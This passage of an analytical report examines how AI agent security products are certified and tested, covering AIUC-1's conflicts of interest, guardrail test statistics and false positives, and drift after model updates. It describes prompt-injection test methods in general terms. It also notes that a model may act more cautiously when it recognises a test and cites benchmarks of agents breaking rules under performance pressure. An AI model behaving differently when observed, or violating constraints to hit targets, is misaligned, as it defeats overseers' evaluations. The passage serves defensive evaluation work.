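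The April 2025 edition of the criteria contains 70 claims under 18 principles. (The NCSC planned to review them every year, so FIOR's 72 claims may come from a later edition.) Forty-five of the 70 fall under themes about developing, building, distributing and supporting software in general. The other 25 deal with the specific product's usability, access controls, data protection and logging. None of the 70 mentions AI agents or prompt injection, and the same list could be used for products such as internet-connected door locks.

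The assessment is still useful. An attacker who took over the gateway could presumably approve any action by any agent, so a gateway with a weak administrator login would be dangerous even if it enforced policy perfectly. A buyer cannot rely on a gateway that does not protect itself. To find out whether self-protection is enough, the buyer needs separate tests in which someone makes agents attempt forbidden actions and counts how many the gateway lets through.

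An NCSC-approved laboratory, not the NCSC itself, has now assessed FIOR's gateway. The assessment has some overlap with the NCSC's interim guidance on agents, such as in protecting logs, but it doesn't show that the gateway enforces the controls in the guidance. The guidance, issued in August 2026, recommends a unique identity for each agent, minimal permissions, network access denied by default, tamper-proof logs and the ability to halt agents immediately. FIOR built the gateway to enforce such controls, so a buyer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the NCSC had checked that it does.

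FIOR also says that no information leaves the customer's enterprise, but Biometric Update found that the assessment report documents outbound encrypted connections to a control system that FIOR hosts, and doesn't specify what data they carry. The statement and the report may be consistent, for instance if FIOR meant only customer data. The relevant claim in the NCSC's 2025 criteria requires a product to exchange sensitive data only over trusted connections, so a product could meet it and still send data to its maker. A bank that forbids outside transfers would have to ask FIOR what data the connections carry, even though the product met 71 claims.

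NCC Group's report is dated 9 November, and FIOR released version 26.2 on 12 November. Finishing an assessment before the release is normal if the assessed and released builds are identical. FIOR could let customers check this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that NCC Group assessed, which they could compare with their own copy. The findings apply only to version 26.2, and any later release needs a new assessment.

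### AIUC's many roles

According to Zeltser, AIUC writes AIUC-1, tests agents, issues certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He credits Zack Korman with the argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. NCC Group, by contrast, doesn't write the criteria it uses and has no insurance business that depends on the grades.

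AIUC has several conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, so it can make a requirement optional if too many customers struggle with it. It also does the testing, so it can choose easier attacks or a lower passing threshold. And it issues the certificates, gaining a certified customer, and possibly an insurance customer, each time it grants one. An auditor who kept reporting awkward findings would need AIUC's permission to continue. None of this shows that AIUC has behaved badly. Zeltser doesn't identify any agent that AIUC certified wrongly, but a buyer would probably have trouble finding out if AIUC had done so.

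Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate. This contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, the party that wants a good result pays for the assessment. But rating agencies don't normally insure the bonds they rate. AIUC's founders argue that this difference gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because its insurance business would expose it directly to losses on certified agents.

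The argument is good if AIUC pays the claims. Suppose a certifier would earn $50,000 by passing a doubtful agent, and passing it would raise the chance of a $1 million insured loss by ten percentage points. The expected extra loss is $100,000, so a certifier that bears the whole loss does better by failing the agent. If it bears only a tenth, its expected cost is $10,000, and it can expect to gain $40,000 by passing the agent.

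But a company that sells insurance may not bear the losses. Many firms design and sell policies for a commission on the premiums, while a separate insurer pays the claims. Some also receive a share of the profit, so heavy claims cost them something, but much less than the full amount. Zeltser reports the founders' argument without saying which company carries the risk, and Schellman's announcement mentions insurance only as one of AIUC's activities. Until AIUC shows how much of each loss it keeps, the insurance isn't strong evidence of strictness.

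Even if AIUC were fully responsible for claims, its incentive would be imperfect. An insurer cares about the losses its policies cover, up to their limits. If an agent leaks a customer's files and the policy excludes that kind of leak, the customer bears the loss. An insurer can also respond to a weak agent by charging a higher premium and leaving the certificate in place. The premium would then reflect the agent's security, but the buyer sees only the certificate.

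Combining roles has advantages. Testers can tell the standard's writers when a requirement fails to catch a real weakness, and insurance claims could show which weaknesses cost money. AIUC has been fairly open about the problem in general terms. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, it asks for transparency about assessors' independence and conflicts of interest, and warns that a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 because AIUC tests every agent, so a type of attack that its tests don't cover will go untested in every certified product.

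### Who accredits the AIUC-1 auditors

An independent accreditation body could reduce some of these concerns. The headline of Schellman's announcement calls the firm the first "accredited auditor" for AIUC-1. The firm's chief executive then mentions that Schellman was the first certification body that ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Because that accreditation is for a different standard, a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that ANAB accredits auditors for AIUC-1 too.

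The ANAB accreditation in the announcement is for ISO/IEC 42001. For AIUC-1, the announcement calls Schellman an "authorized auditor" and describes a partnership with AIUC. AIUC refers to "AIUC-1-accredited external auditors", which fits Zeltser's point that AIUC does the accrediting. ANAB's accreditation gives some reason to think that Schellman employs competent AI auditors, but it doesn't mean that ANAB supervises their work on AIUC-1 or would hear a complaint about it.

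A national accreditation body reviews a certification body's procedures, observes some of its audits, and can withdraw its accreditation. This makes gross negligence riskier, but the certification body still has an incentive to please the company it audits, because that company chooses and pays it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether that wish matters comes from a two-year field experiment on audits of industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, much as AI suppliers do.

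The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians went back to a random selection of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
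- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making up figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good to be true.

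The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, a modest reduction.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the most effect, because the plants received all four together. Random assignment may achieve little without repeat measurements, or repeat measurements may work nearly as well on their own. The comparison with AI is also limited, because Gujarat's auditors worked in a cheap and apparently corrupt market, whereas a large American audit firm has a reputation to lose and could face lawsuits. Nobody has shown that AI auditors fabricate results on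 a similar scale.

The AI case is more worrying, though, because some findings are harder to verify after the fact. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but a judgement about whether an agent's defences are "appropriate" leaves an auditor far more room to be generous without lying. This problem affects the AIUC-1 controls that an auditor checks by reading policies. Technical tests are closer to the Gujarat case, provided that the tester keeps the attacks and the configuration so that someone else can repeat them.

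### Other ways to choose an assessor

A supplier that chooses its own auditor can find one that understands its technology, agree a timetable and compare prices. This becomes a problem when auditors compete by being undemanding. Zeltser recalls that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged confidence in SOC 2, an older form of report on a company's security controls. In Schellman's announcement, AIUC's co-founder says the partnership makes certification "faster and more efficient". That is welcome if it comes from better tools or less duplicated paperwork, but a buyer can't tell from the outside whether it also comes from asking fewer questions.

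Random assignment would stop suppliers from shopping for a lenient auditor. It works best with a large pool of competent assessors and an administrator everyone trusts. AIUC-1 has only a few accredited auditors, so some assignments might go to a firm with no spare staff or little knowledge of the product. A supplier could also reject the scheme, which Gujarat's plants could not do because the law required the audit. A larger problem is that random assignment would not change AIUC's tests or its final decision. Assigning the technical tests to outside laboratories would make more sense for AIUC-1.

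State licensing is closer to the British approach. The NCSC uses the same principle in its new Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, in which approved companies attack critical organisations' systems under realistic conditions. The NCSC assesses the companies against its own standard. A government agency earns no fee for passing a particular product, and it can remove a laboratory that does poor work. But licensing can create a shortage of assessors. Infinum says it is one of only four authorised test facilities for Cyber Resilience Testing.

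Licensing also gives assessors only limited independence from suppliers. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross domain product assurance* describes how Acubed IT, a supplier to government and defence customers, engaged NCC Group to assess its product so that it could demonstrate the product's security more clearly to customers and procurement teams. The state controlled which laboratories could do the assessment, but the supplier chose one of them and paid it. A graded report with no pass mark reduces this conflict of interest slightly, because a laboratory can record one claim as doubtful without denying the supplier a certificate.

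Insurers could instead commission the tests themselves before they agree to cover an agent. An insurer that pays claims out of its own funds needs accurate information about the agent, so it would have a reason to pay for difficult tests. The incentive is strongest when the insurer has no share in the certification business. An outside insurer that relied on AIUC-1 certificates could compare claims on certified and uncertified agents and find out within a few years whether certification predicted smaller losses. It would need to allow for the possibility that careful suppliers are more likely to seek certification. If it published the comparison, buyers would have evidence that no certificate can currently provide.

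Repeat testing seems the easiest change to introduce. A laboratory with no financial tie to AIUC could retest a random selection of certified agents, using the recorded configurations and some attacks of its own. A fund to which all certified suppliers contribute would pay for the work. If AIUC had issued 60 certificates and 6 were undeserved, a laboratory that retested 10 agents would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the 6. AIUC would not know in advance which agents the laboratory would pick, so it would have a reason to be careful with all 60.

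## What passing a guardrail or agent test shows

A retest by an independent laboratory would give a buyer a second score for an agent, but the buyer would still have to judge what a good score proves. That depends on how many attacks the laboratory tried, how varied they were, and how closely they resembled the attacks the agent will face in use.

### How a laboratory builds a test

In an agent test, the laboratory gives the agent a task, plants an attack in its input and checks whether the agent does something forbidden, such as emailing a customer's file to a stranger. In a guardrail test, the laboratory sends attacks to a filter and counts how many the filter blocks. An attack that gets past the filter may still fail if the model ignores it.

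Both kinds of test need attack cases, harmless cases and a scoring rule, plus a pass level if the result is pass or fail. The harmless cases matter because a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score on the attacks.

In its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), SecureIQLab, a commercial testing laboratory in Texas, sets out 32 scenarios for testing guardrail products. Twenty-four contain attacks, such as instructions hidden in a retrieved document, attempts to extract another user's data, and huge prompts meant to run up costs. The other eight contain harmless material that resembles an attack, such as a training text about prompt injection, an invoice number that looks like a password, or a very long contract to be summarised. The laboratory installs each product with the supplier's recommended default settings and runs each case several times.

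A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it logs without blocking, and nothing if it does neither. The penalty for silent blocking makes sense, since security staff can't investigate an attack they never hear about. But very different products can end up with the same score, as these invented ones do:

| Product | What it does with attacks | Score | Attacks that get through |
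|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocks and logs three-quarters, misses the rest | 75% | 25% |
| B | Blocks all of them, logs none | 75% | 0% |
| C | Blocks and logs two-thirds, only logs the rest | 75% | 33% |

A buyer who mainly wants to block attacks needs the score breakdown rather than the total score. SecureIQLab also weights its scores by risk and business relevance, but its plan doesn't list the weights.

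The plan has no overall pass level either, and there is no agreed figure it could adopt. F5, which sells network security products and a guardrail, acknowledges in *Setting the standard* that the industry has no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for evaluating whether AI security controls work.

NSS Labs, another testing company, released its own method in April 2026. The company evaluates guardrail products on eight dimensions, including prompt injection, data theft and agents' use of tools, and runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations. It tests each product only on the features that the supplier documents publicly. This is fair to specialised products, but a product with few documented features gets a shorter test, so two products with good results may have been tested on quite different features.

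Coverage is a particular problem for agents. SecureIQLab excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP connections from its test. One of its 24 attack scenarios concerns unsafe tool use, but the laboratory says it doesn't evaluate the full infrastructure around an agent. A product like FIOR's gateway would probably be out of scope, so this test wouldn't fill the gap that NCC Group's assessment left. The NSS Labs method might fill it, because tool use is one of its eight dimensions.

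A test can also miss how a guardrail behaves when overloaded. A filter that normally stops 99% of attacks may stop none during an outage. NSS Labs' *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, a white paper from March 2026, advises buyers to ask whether a product lets everything through or blocks everything when one of its components times out. It also recommends testing with the buyer's own document-retrieval system, because hidden instructions often arrive in retrieved documents.

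### Who pays for the tests

When SecureIQLab (2026) announced its comparison of guardrail products, it said that it was funding all the work itself and that no supplier would influence the results. However, the test plan lets suppliers buy the right to use their results in marketing. Suppliers are more likely to buy that right if they score well, so the laboratory has some interest in good scores even though nobody commissioned the test.

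The plan makes it harder for suppliers to hide bad results. A supplier can withdraw only for limited reasons, for example because its product isn't yet on general sale. If it withdraws after testing, the report lists the product as "Tested, not published", and a buyer can ask why.

The funding of the NSS Labs white paper is less clear. NSS Labs developed it with F5, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The paper lists employees of all three as contributors but gives no funding source. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) describes the three companies as giving "support", which could mean money, staff time or both. The white paper's main advice is to demand independent tests before buying. This is sensible, but NSS Labs sells such tests and would benefit if buyers followed it. Keysight, which makes test equipment, is the lead partner for NSS Labs'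 April test method.

SecureIQLab considered 18 products for its comparison, including guardrails from Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in the register of the security-testing standards organisation AMTSO, gives the publication date as 20 July 2026, shortly before the Black Hat security conference in August. Web and news searches found no scores from this comparison or from the NSS Labs test, though either laboratory may have published some.

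SecureIQLab's results for one guardrail are public because F5 commissioned a separate test and advertised the outcome. According to F5 (2026), its product AI Guardrails blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%, and let 323 through. It blocked 99.33% of prompt injections. F5 says that it "engaged" the laboratory but had no part in designing or running the test. The 98.36% is the share of attacks blocked, so it isn't comparable with a score under the newer rule that penalises silent blocking. According to F5's *AI security with evidence*, the attacks were aimed at a single OpenAI model.

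### How much a score proves

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts to attack an agent and none succeeds. The agent may still have a weakness that didn't show up. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If all 2,000 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 0.15%. At any higher rate, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

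Attackers can try more than once. Even at a success rate of 0.15%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9985^1000). The true rate may be far below the bound, which would make the attacker's chances much lower, but 2,000 failed attempts are not enough to show this.

If some attacks succeed, the tester can use the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a true rate p, the probability of exactly k successes in n independent attempts is

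P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If the tester saw x successes, the lower limit is the p for which P(X ≥ x) = 0.025, and the upper limit is the p for which P(X ≤ x) = 0.025. An agent that gave way to 12 of 400 injections has an observed rate of 3% and an interval from 1.6% to 5.2%. For F5's 323 misses in 19,679 attacks, the observed rate is 1.64% and the interval runs from 1.47% to 1.83%.

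An agent can pass a test even if its true attack success rate is above the limit. Suppose a scheme requires that no more than 1% of attacks succeed, and the tester makes 2,000 independent attempts. An agent passes if 20 or fewer attempts succeed. An agent with a true rate of 1.3% still has about a 14% chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the scheme would have to fail any agent against which more than 12 attempts succeed.

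All these figures assume independent attempts, but test attacks are rarely independent. A laboratory may write 40 types of attack and produce 50 variants of each by changing names, language or format. A filter that detects one variant of a type will probably detect most of the others. In the extreme case, if all variants of a type succeed or fail together, the 2,000 attempts provide only as much information as 40, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to about 7%.

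Most real cases lie between these extremes. If each type has m variants whose results have a correlation of r, then n attempts are roughly equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 50 variants of each type and a correlation of only 0.1, 2,000 attempts are equivalent to about 340 independent ones, and the bound after a clean result is 0.9%, six times the bound for 2,000 independent attempts.

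F5 claims that the number of attacks in its test ensures "breadth and statistical confidence". A large number reduces the role of chance, but 20,000 variants of a few ideas would have little breadth. The interval of 1.47% to 1.83% is therefore probably too narrow, but estimating by how much requires knowing how many distinct attacks there were.

F5's announcement also describes a smaller SecureIQLab test, in which AI Guardrails combined with F5's web application firewall blocked 95% of prompt injections. AI Guardrails blocked 99.33% in the larger test, so the share that got through was more than seven times as high in the smaller one (5% versus 0.67%). The smaller test may have used harder attacks. It may also have used so few injections that the difference is due to chance. If 2 of 40 injections got through, for example, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 0.6% to 17%.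 The announcement doesn't give the number of injections in either test. A buyer who saw only the 99.33% figure would think the product's performance was known more precisely than it is.

### False alarms

Most messages to a real agent are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a guardrail detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and one message in 10,000 is an attack. A million messages then contain 100 attacks, and the guardrail catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is less than 1%.

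In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the share of messages that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

The result depends heavily on b. In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99% of the same guardrail's alarms would be real. AWS uses a roughly balanced test set in a benchmark for models that look for security flaws in code, but it reports the two error rates separately. This lets readers put their own b into the formula, which they couldn't do with a single accuracy figure.

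If the guardrail in the example only alerts staff, they will have to read roughly 106 alerts to find one attack, and may well stop reading them. If it blocks messages automatically, it will block about 100 legitimate messages for every attack it stops. NSS Labs warns that too many false positives lead to alert fatigue and push employees towards AI tools their company hasn't approved. An administrator who gets enough complaints may also loosen the filter, and the tested detection rate will then no longer apply.

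The guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500 for half the alarms in the example to be real. A tester would need to run about 32,000 independent harmless messages without a false alarm to show a rate that low with 95% confidence, by the rule of 3/n.

SecureIQLab's eight harmless scenarios help find typical mistakes but are a poor way to estimate how often they occur. Because the scenarios are designed to resemble attacks, a guardrail will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary messages. A buyer can get a more relevant figure by running the guardrail on a few weeks of its own past messages and checking what it flags.

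F5's announcement gives no false-positive rate for AI Guardrails, so a buyer can't do the calculation. Testers can easily report one. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), which covers a cloud security service that isn't an AI guardrail, reports that the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples, or about 0.4%. If the guardrail in the example had that rate, which is low by most standards, only about 2.5% of its alarms would be real.

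### Attackers who choose their attacks

The statistical bounds hold only for attacks drawn in the same way as the test cases. A pollster can generalize from 1,000 randomly chosen voters because every voter had the same chance of being asked. Nobody can randomly sample next year's attacks on an agent, so a laboratory tests with attacks it has collected or thought of, and attackers can use others.

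Even within a single test, the average success rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can choose which attacks to use. In F5's results, 1.64% of all attacks got through, but 4.3% of those in the unsafe outputs category did. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 42 to have an even chance of success using the full mix of attacks, but 16 using only that category. NSS Labs gives evasion techniques extra weight in its scores because one that works can get a whole class of attacks past a product.

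If 2% of attempts succeed, every attack text might work one time in 50, or one text in 50 might work every time while the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds a working text can use it against every customer with the same product and settings. SecureIQLab runs each case several times, which could distinguish the two possibilities if the report gives results for individual cases and not just the average.

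Defences that do well on a fixed set of tests can do worse against attackers who adapt. NSS Labs warns that AI security controls may degrade in this way after a good initial assessment, though this is the company's judgement and not a measurement. Ordinary cloud firewalls provide some related evidence. SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 of them and found that the best overall security score was 98.5%, but the group's average for resisting advanced evasion was below 50%. This shows that products can be good at stopping attacks in their usual form and much worse at stopping disguised ones. AI guardrails work differently, so the gap may not be the same size for them.

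### Familiar tests

A supplier that has seen the test cases can train its filter on the attack texts. If it does, the 3/n rule is useless, because the supplier has fixed exactly the cases that the tester counts.

Laboratories can keep their tests secret to prevent this. NSS Labs doesn't give suppliers full access to the test cases in advance. SecureIQLab publishes the name and aim of each scenario and asks anyone who wants details to get in touch. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. A tester might count a harmless message as an attack, or fail to notice that a product wasn't installed properly. SecureIQLab therefore gives suppliers two weeks to dispute their results, and retests where they can show a configuration error. Suppliers need to see some of the evidence to dispute a result, and each test case they see becomes less useful in the next test.

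New test cases solve part of the problem. SecureIQLab says it runs its tests on a platform where AI agents generate and adapt the attacks. This should make new attacks easier to produce, but it complicates the statistics. If the platform adapts its attacks to each product, two products face different tests. Attempts are also not independent when each depends on the result of the last, and attacks written by the same few models may share patterns that human attacks lack.

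A laboratory could test products on both old and new cases. If a product blocks 99% of the old attacks but only 90% of new attacks of the same types and difficulty, its supplier has probably tuned it to the old ones. Publishing both figures would give suppliers less reason to tune their products this way.

An AI model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. SecureIQLab uses only synthetic, anonymised or purpose-built data, including planted secrets that reveal leaks. This protects real customers, but implausible names or an oddly empty mailbox might make a model more cautious than it would be in deployment. Its score would then be too high, even if the supplier had done nothing wrong. SecureIQLab's plan doesn't include a check for this.

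Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by making the environment look like a real office, with a cluttered inbox and ordinary mistakes in the records. With a customer's permission, they could also plant harmless test attacks among the messages to a running agent and compare the results with those from the laboratory. If the agent did much worse in real use, the model might have recognised the laboratory test, though different settings could also explain the gap.

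### What a pass is still good for

A test can reveal that a product is bad even if it doesn't predict next year's attacks. A bad score is stronger evidence than a good one, because a product that can't stop well-known attacks is unlikely to stop a skilled attacker. In the smaller of F5's two tests, its web application firewall scored 19% by itself against attacks on language models, and 97% with AI Guardrails added. This result could show a company that it was wrong to assume its existing firewall would protect its new chatbot.

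Comparisons are also useful if every product faces the same attacks. SecureIQLab tested 12 cloud firewalls on identical infrastructure against more than 4,500 attacks, and their security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%. Buyers would probably not have learned of the lowest score from that firewall's supplier. Small differences are weak evidence that one product is better, though. If one guardrail blocks 98% of 2,000 attacks and another blocks 98.5%, chance could easily account for the gap, even if every attack is independent.

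Testing also leads vendors to fix faults. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*, NSS Labs found ways to bypass conventional firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. Both companies updated their products, and new tests confirmed that the updates worked. Customers who installed the updates benefited even if they had never heard of the test.

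Finally, a supplier can repeat a test to find regressions, things that used to work and no longer do. If 40 of 2,000 attacks succeeded against last month's version of an agent and 80 succeed against this month's, something has probably gone wrong. An old, familiar test set is good enough for this, because the supplier needs to know whether its agent has become vulnerable to attacks it used to resist. A supplier that changes its product every week would do better to run its own tests before each release than to wait for AIUC's quarterly ones.

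## Why the certified configuration and the running system differ

Test results, good or bad, apply to the system the tester attacked, and a customer may be running a different one. The assessment may have left out features the customer uses, someone may have changed the agent since then, or the customer may have connected it to software that no assessor has tested it with.

### What the scope leaves out

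Under AIUC-1, the supplier's freedom to choose what to certify extends to tools, data flows and deployment context, as Zeltser notes. Customers therefore need a scope statement precise enough to compare with what they run. For an invented refund agent, an adequate scope statement might read:

> Refund Assistant 4.2 was assessed in August 2026 against the July 2026 release of AIUC-1, including optional requirement C009. The assessed configuration uses the 1 June 2026 version of the Example-3 model, with the default input filter switched on. Shoppers use web chat and may attach PDFs. The assistant can look up orders (read-only), issue refunds of up to $200, and send email to the address on the order. The assessment did not cover voice calls, customers' own tools, or MCP connections.

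If the scope statement specifies the refund limit and the connected systems, a retailer that has raised the limit to $500 or connected its stock database can see that its installation is outside the scope. A vague statement, such as "our customer-service agent and associated guardrails", fits almost any installation, including many that are very different from the one the assessor saw.

The statement should name the interface because results from one interface may not hold for another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions, tested OpenAI models through the chat website and through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the models. The same model behaved very differently in the two, although OpenAI presents them as identical or nearly identical.

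The public description in UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* is more precise than the vague example but much less precise than the adequate one. It lists three products but no model versions, tools or permissions, though UiPath directs customers to its Trust Center for more documentation. One of the three products is "Agents", which could cover both an agent that reads invoices and one that pays them. UiPath claims the certification proves its safeguards "actually work when put to the test", but this can be true only of the configurations the testers used.

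An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't certify any particular agent, however precise its scope. In its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), UL Solutions makes this explicit to the companies it assesses.

### What each change puts in doubt

AIUC's July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board lists the kinds of change that should make an institution reassess an agent. It doesn't match these changes to AIUC-1's requirements, but most can be matched by looking at what each requirement covers.

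| Change | Evidence in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, model version, provider or safety settings | Attack tests (B001), tool-call tests (D004) | The new model may follow planted instructions that the old one ignored |
| System prompt, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | Attack tests, input filter (B005) | Hostile text may arrive by a route the filter doesn't screen |
| Data sources or their sensitivity | Limits on data access (A003), protection of personal data (A006) | The agent can leak things it didn't previously hold |
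| Tools, connected systems or code execution | Approved services (B006), tool restrictions (D003), tool-call tests | Nobody has attacked the agent through the new tool |
| Permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds | Data access limits, transaction caps (D003) | A successful attack can do more damage |
| Memory, autonomy or work with other agents | Attack tests, separation of customers' data (A005) | An instruction stored on Monday may take effect on Thursday |
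| Monitoring, logging or human oversight | Attack detection (B002), activity logs (E015) | Attacks may succeed no more often but go unnoticed |
| Hosting or supply chain | Security of the environment (B008), record of processing locations (E011) | The new host may have weaker access controls |
| Scale, customers or intended use | Risk taxonomy (C001) and the tests based on it | The testers looked for the old use's risks |
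| Threats, incidents or newly found capabilities | Attack tests, attack detection | Attackers have methods that the tests didn't include |

Different changes make different parts of the evidence out of date. If the supplier replaces the model, the old attack tests lose much of their value, but a $200 cap in the payment software still works. If a customer raises the cap to $2,000, the success rate from the attack tests should still hold, but each successful attack may cost ten times as much.

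### Measured changes in behaviour

Replacing a model with its successor can make an agent considerably worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), since updated with 2026 models, gives agents 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. Each task has two versions, one that pressures the agent to reach the target and one that orders it to. The rate of serious violations rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% with Grok 4.1 to 62.8% with Grok 4.20. It fell in five of the nine pairs of models, but only the GPT and Grok changes were too large to attribute to chance. Because the tasks are artificial and AI models did the scoring, the percentages are weak evidence of failure rates in real use, but better evidence that an old model's results can't be used for its successor.

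Retesting with the wrong attacks can also miss a decline in security. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive generations of four model families. For GPT models, the success rate of text-only attacks fell by 4%, but the success rate of multimodal attacks, which combine text with other media such as images, rose by 18%. A supplier that retested only with text would have reported an improvement.

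In these comparisons the supplier at least knows that it has a new model. Providers of hosted models also change weights, safety policies and the systems that run the models without changing the address that customers' software connects to, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). It cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. An agent could therefore change even if its supplier hasn't changed its own code.

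*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large changes between mid-August and early October in models tested through the same API. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, adds that ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The experimenters used a model name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. It took a repeated test to discover the change, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* goes too far in concluding that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught".

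A supplier can instead ask for a dated version of a model, but even that may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 in an experiment on how an evaluating model influences agents that adapt to it. The measure of this influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. A fault in the June runs could also produce eight exact zeros, so the result is a reason to check dated versions but doesn't prove that OpenAI altered one.

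### When to reassess

A certifier can tie its findings to one version of a product, as NCC Group did with version 26.2 of FIOR's gateway, so that customers know which version it examined. But if the supplier releases a new version every week, the certificate is out of date within a week, and the version number doesn't show changes to a hosted model the product relies on.

Retesting at fixed intervals, as AIUC does every quarter, can catch changes that nobody reported, but only at the next test. A supplier with weekly releases ships about 13 between tests. If each has a 5% chance of seriously weakening the agent, the chance that at least one does so in that time is about 49% (1 − 0.95¹³). A weakness that appears at a random point in the quarter will last six or seven weeks on average before testers return. Their tests also won't reveal what an individual customer has changed.

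AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent when something material changes. The institution defines an operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, users, data, tools, limits and approval rules it has approved for the agent. When something changes, it works out which risks, controls and tests the change affects. It can repeat only those tests if it can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If the change takes the agent outside the envelope, the institution has to revisit its decision to deploy. EU law has a related trigger for high-risk systems, called substantial modification.

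Older forms of certification have similar rules. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* requires the healthcare organisations it certifies to report changes affecting their certification during its three-year term. AACI then reviews the nature and impact of each change. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, requires bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 to keep the authority to suspend a certificate or reduce its scope.

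A change triggers reassessment only if someone notices it and admits that it matters. A supplier that has to pay for a reassessment has a reason to call a change minor. The trigger in AIUC-1 is narrower than the one AIUC recommends to banks. Requirement E004 requires approval for model selection, material changes to the main prompt, added or removed guardrails and changes to users' workflow, and C002 requires the company to test such changes internally before deployment. New tools, wider permissions and longer memory are covered only if the company decides that they have a material effect. An unannounced update by the model provider doesn't count as model selection, because the supplier didn't choose it.

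Small changes can also add up. Suppose an agent resists 95% of attacks and loses 8% of its resistance at each of four updates. No update reaches the 10% shift that E004 gives as an example, but after the fourth the agent resists only 68% of attacks. Suppliers can avoid this by comparing each new version with both the certified version and the previous one.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple statistic for comparing versions. The tester sends the same saved requests to versions t and t+1 and records whether each one answers, abstains, escalates to a person or authorises an action. The drift is the probability that the outcomes differ:

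D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t selects. If 30 of 1,000 requests have a different outcome, D is about 3%. Some of that may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A tester should therefore run the old version twice to see how much it varies. D also misses changes within an outcome. If both versions authorise a refund but the new one sends it to the wrong account, D doesn't change. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well, and adding new requests to the saved ones.

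The three approaches work best together. The certificate should record the version, a known change should trigger the tests it affects, and scheduled tests should check for changes that nobody reported.

### Safe parts, unsafe system

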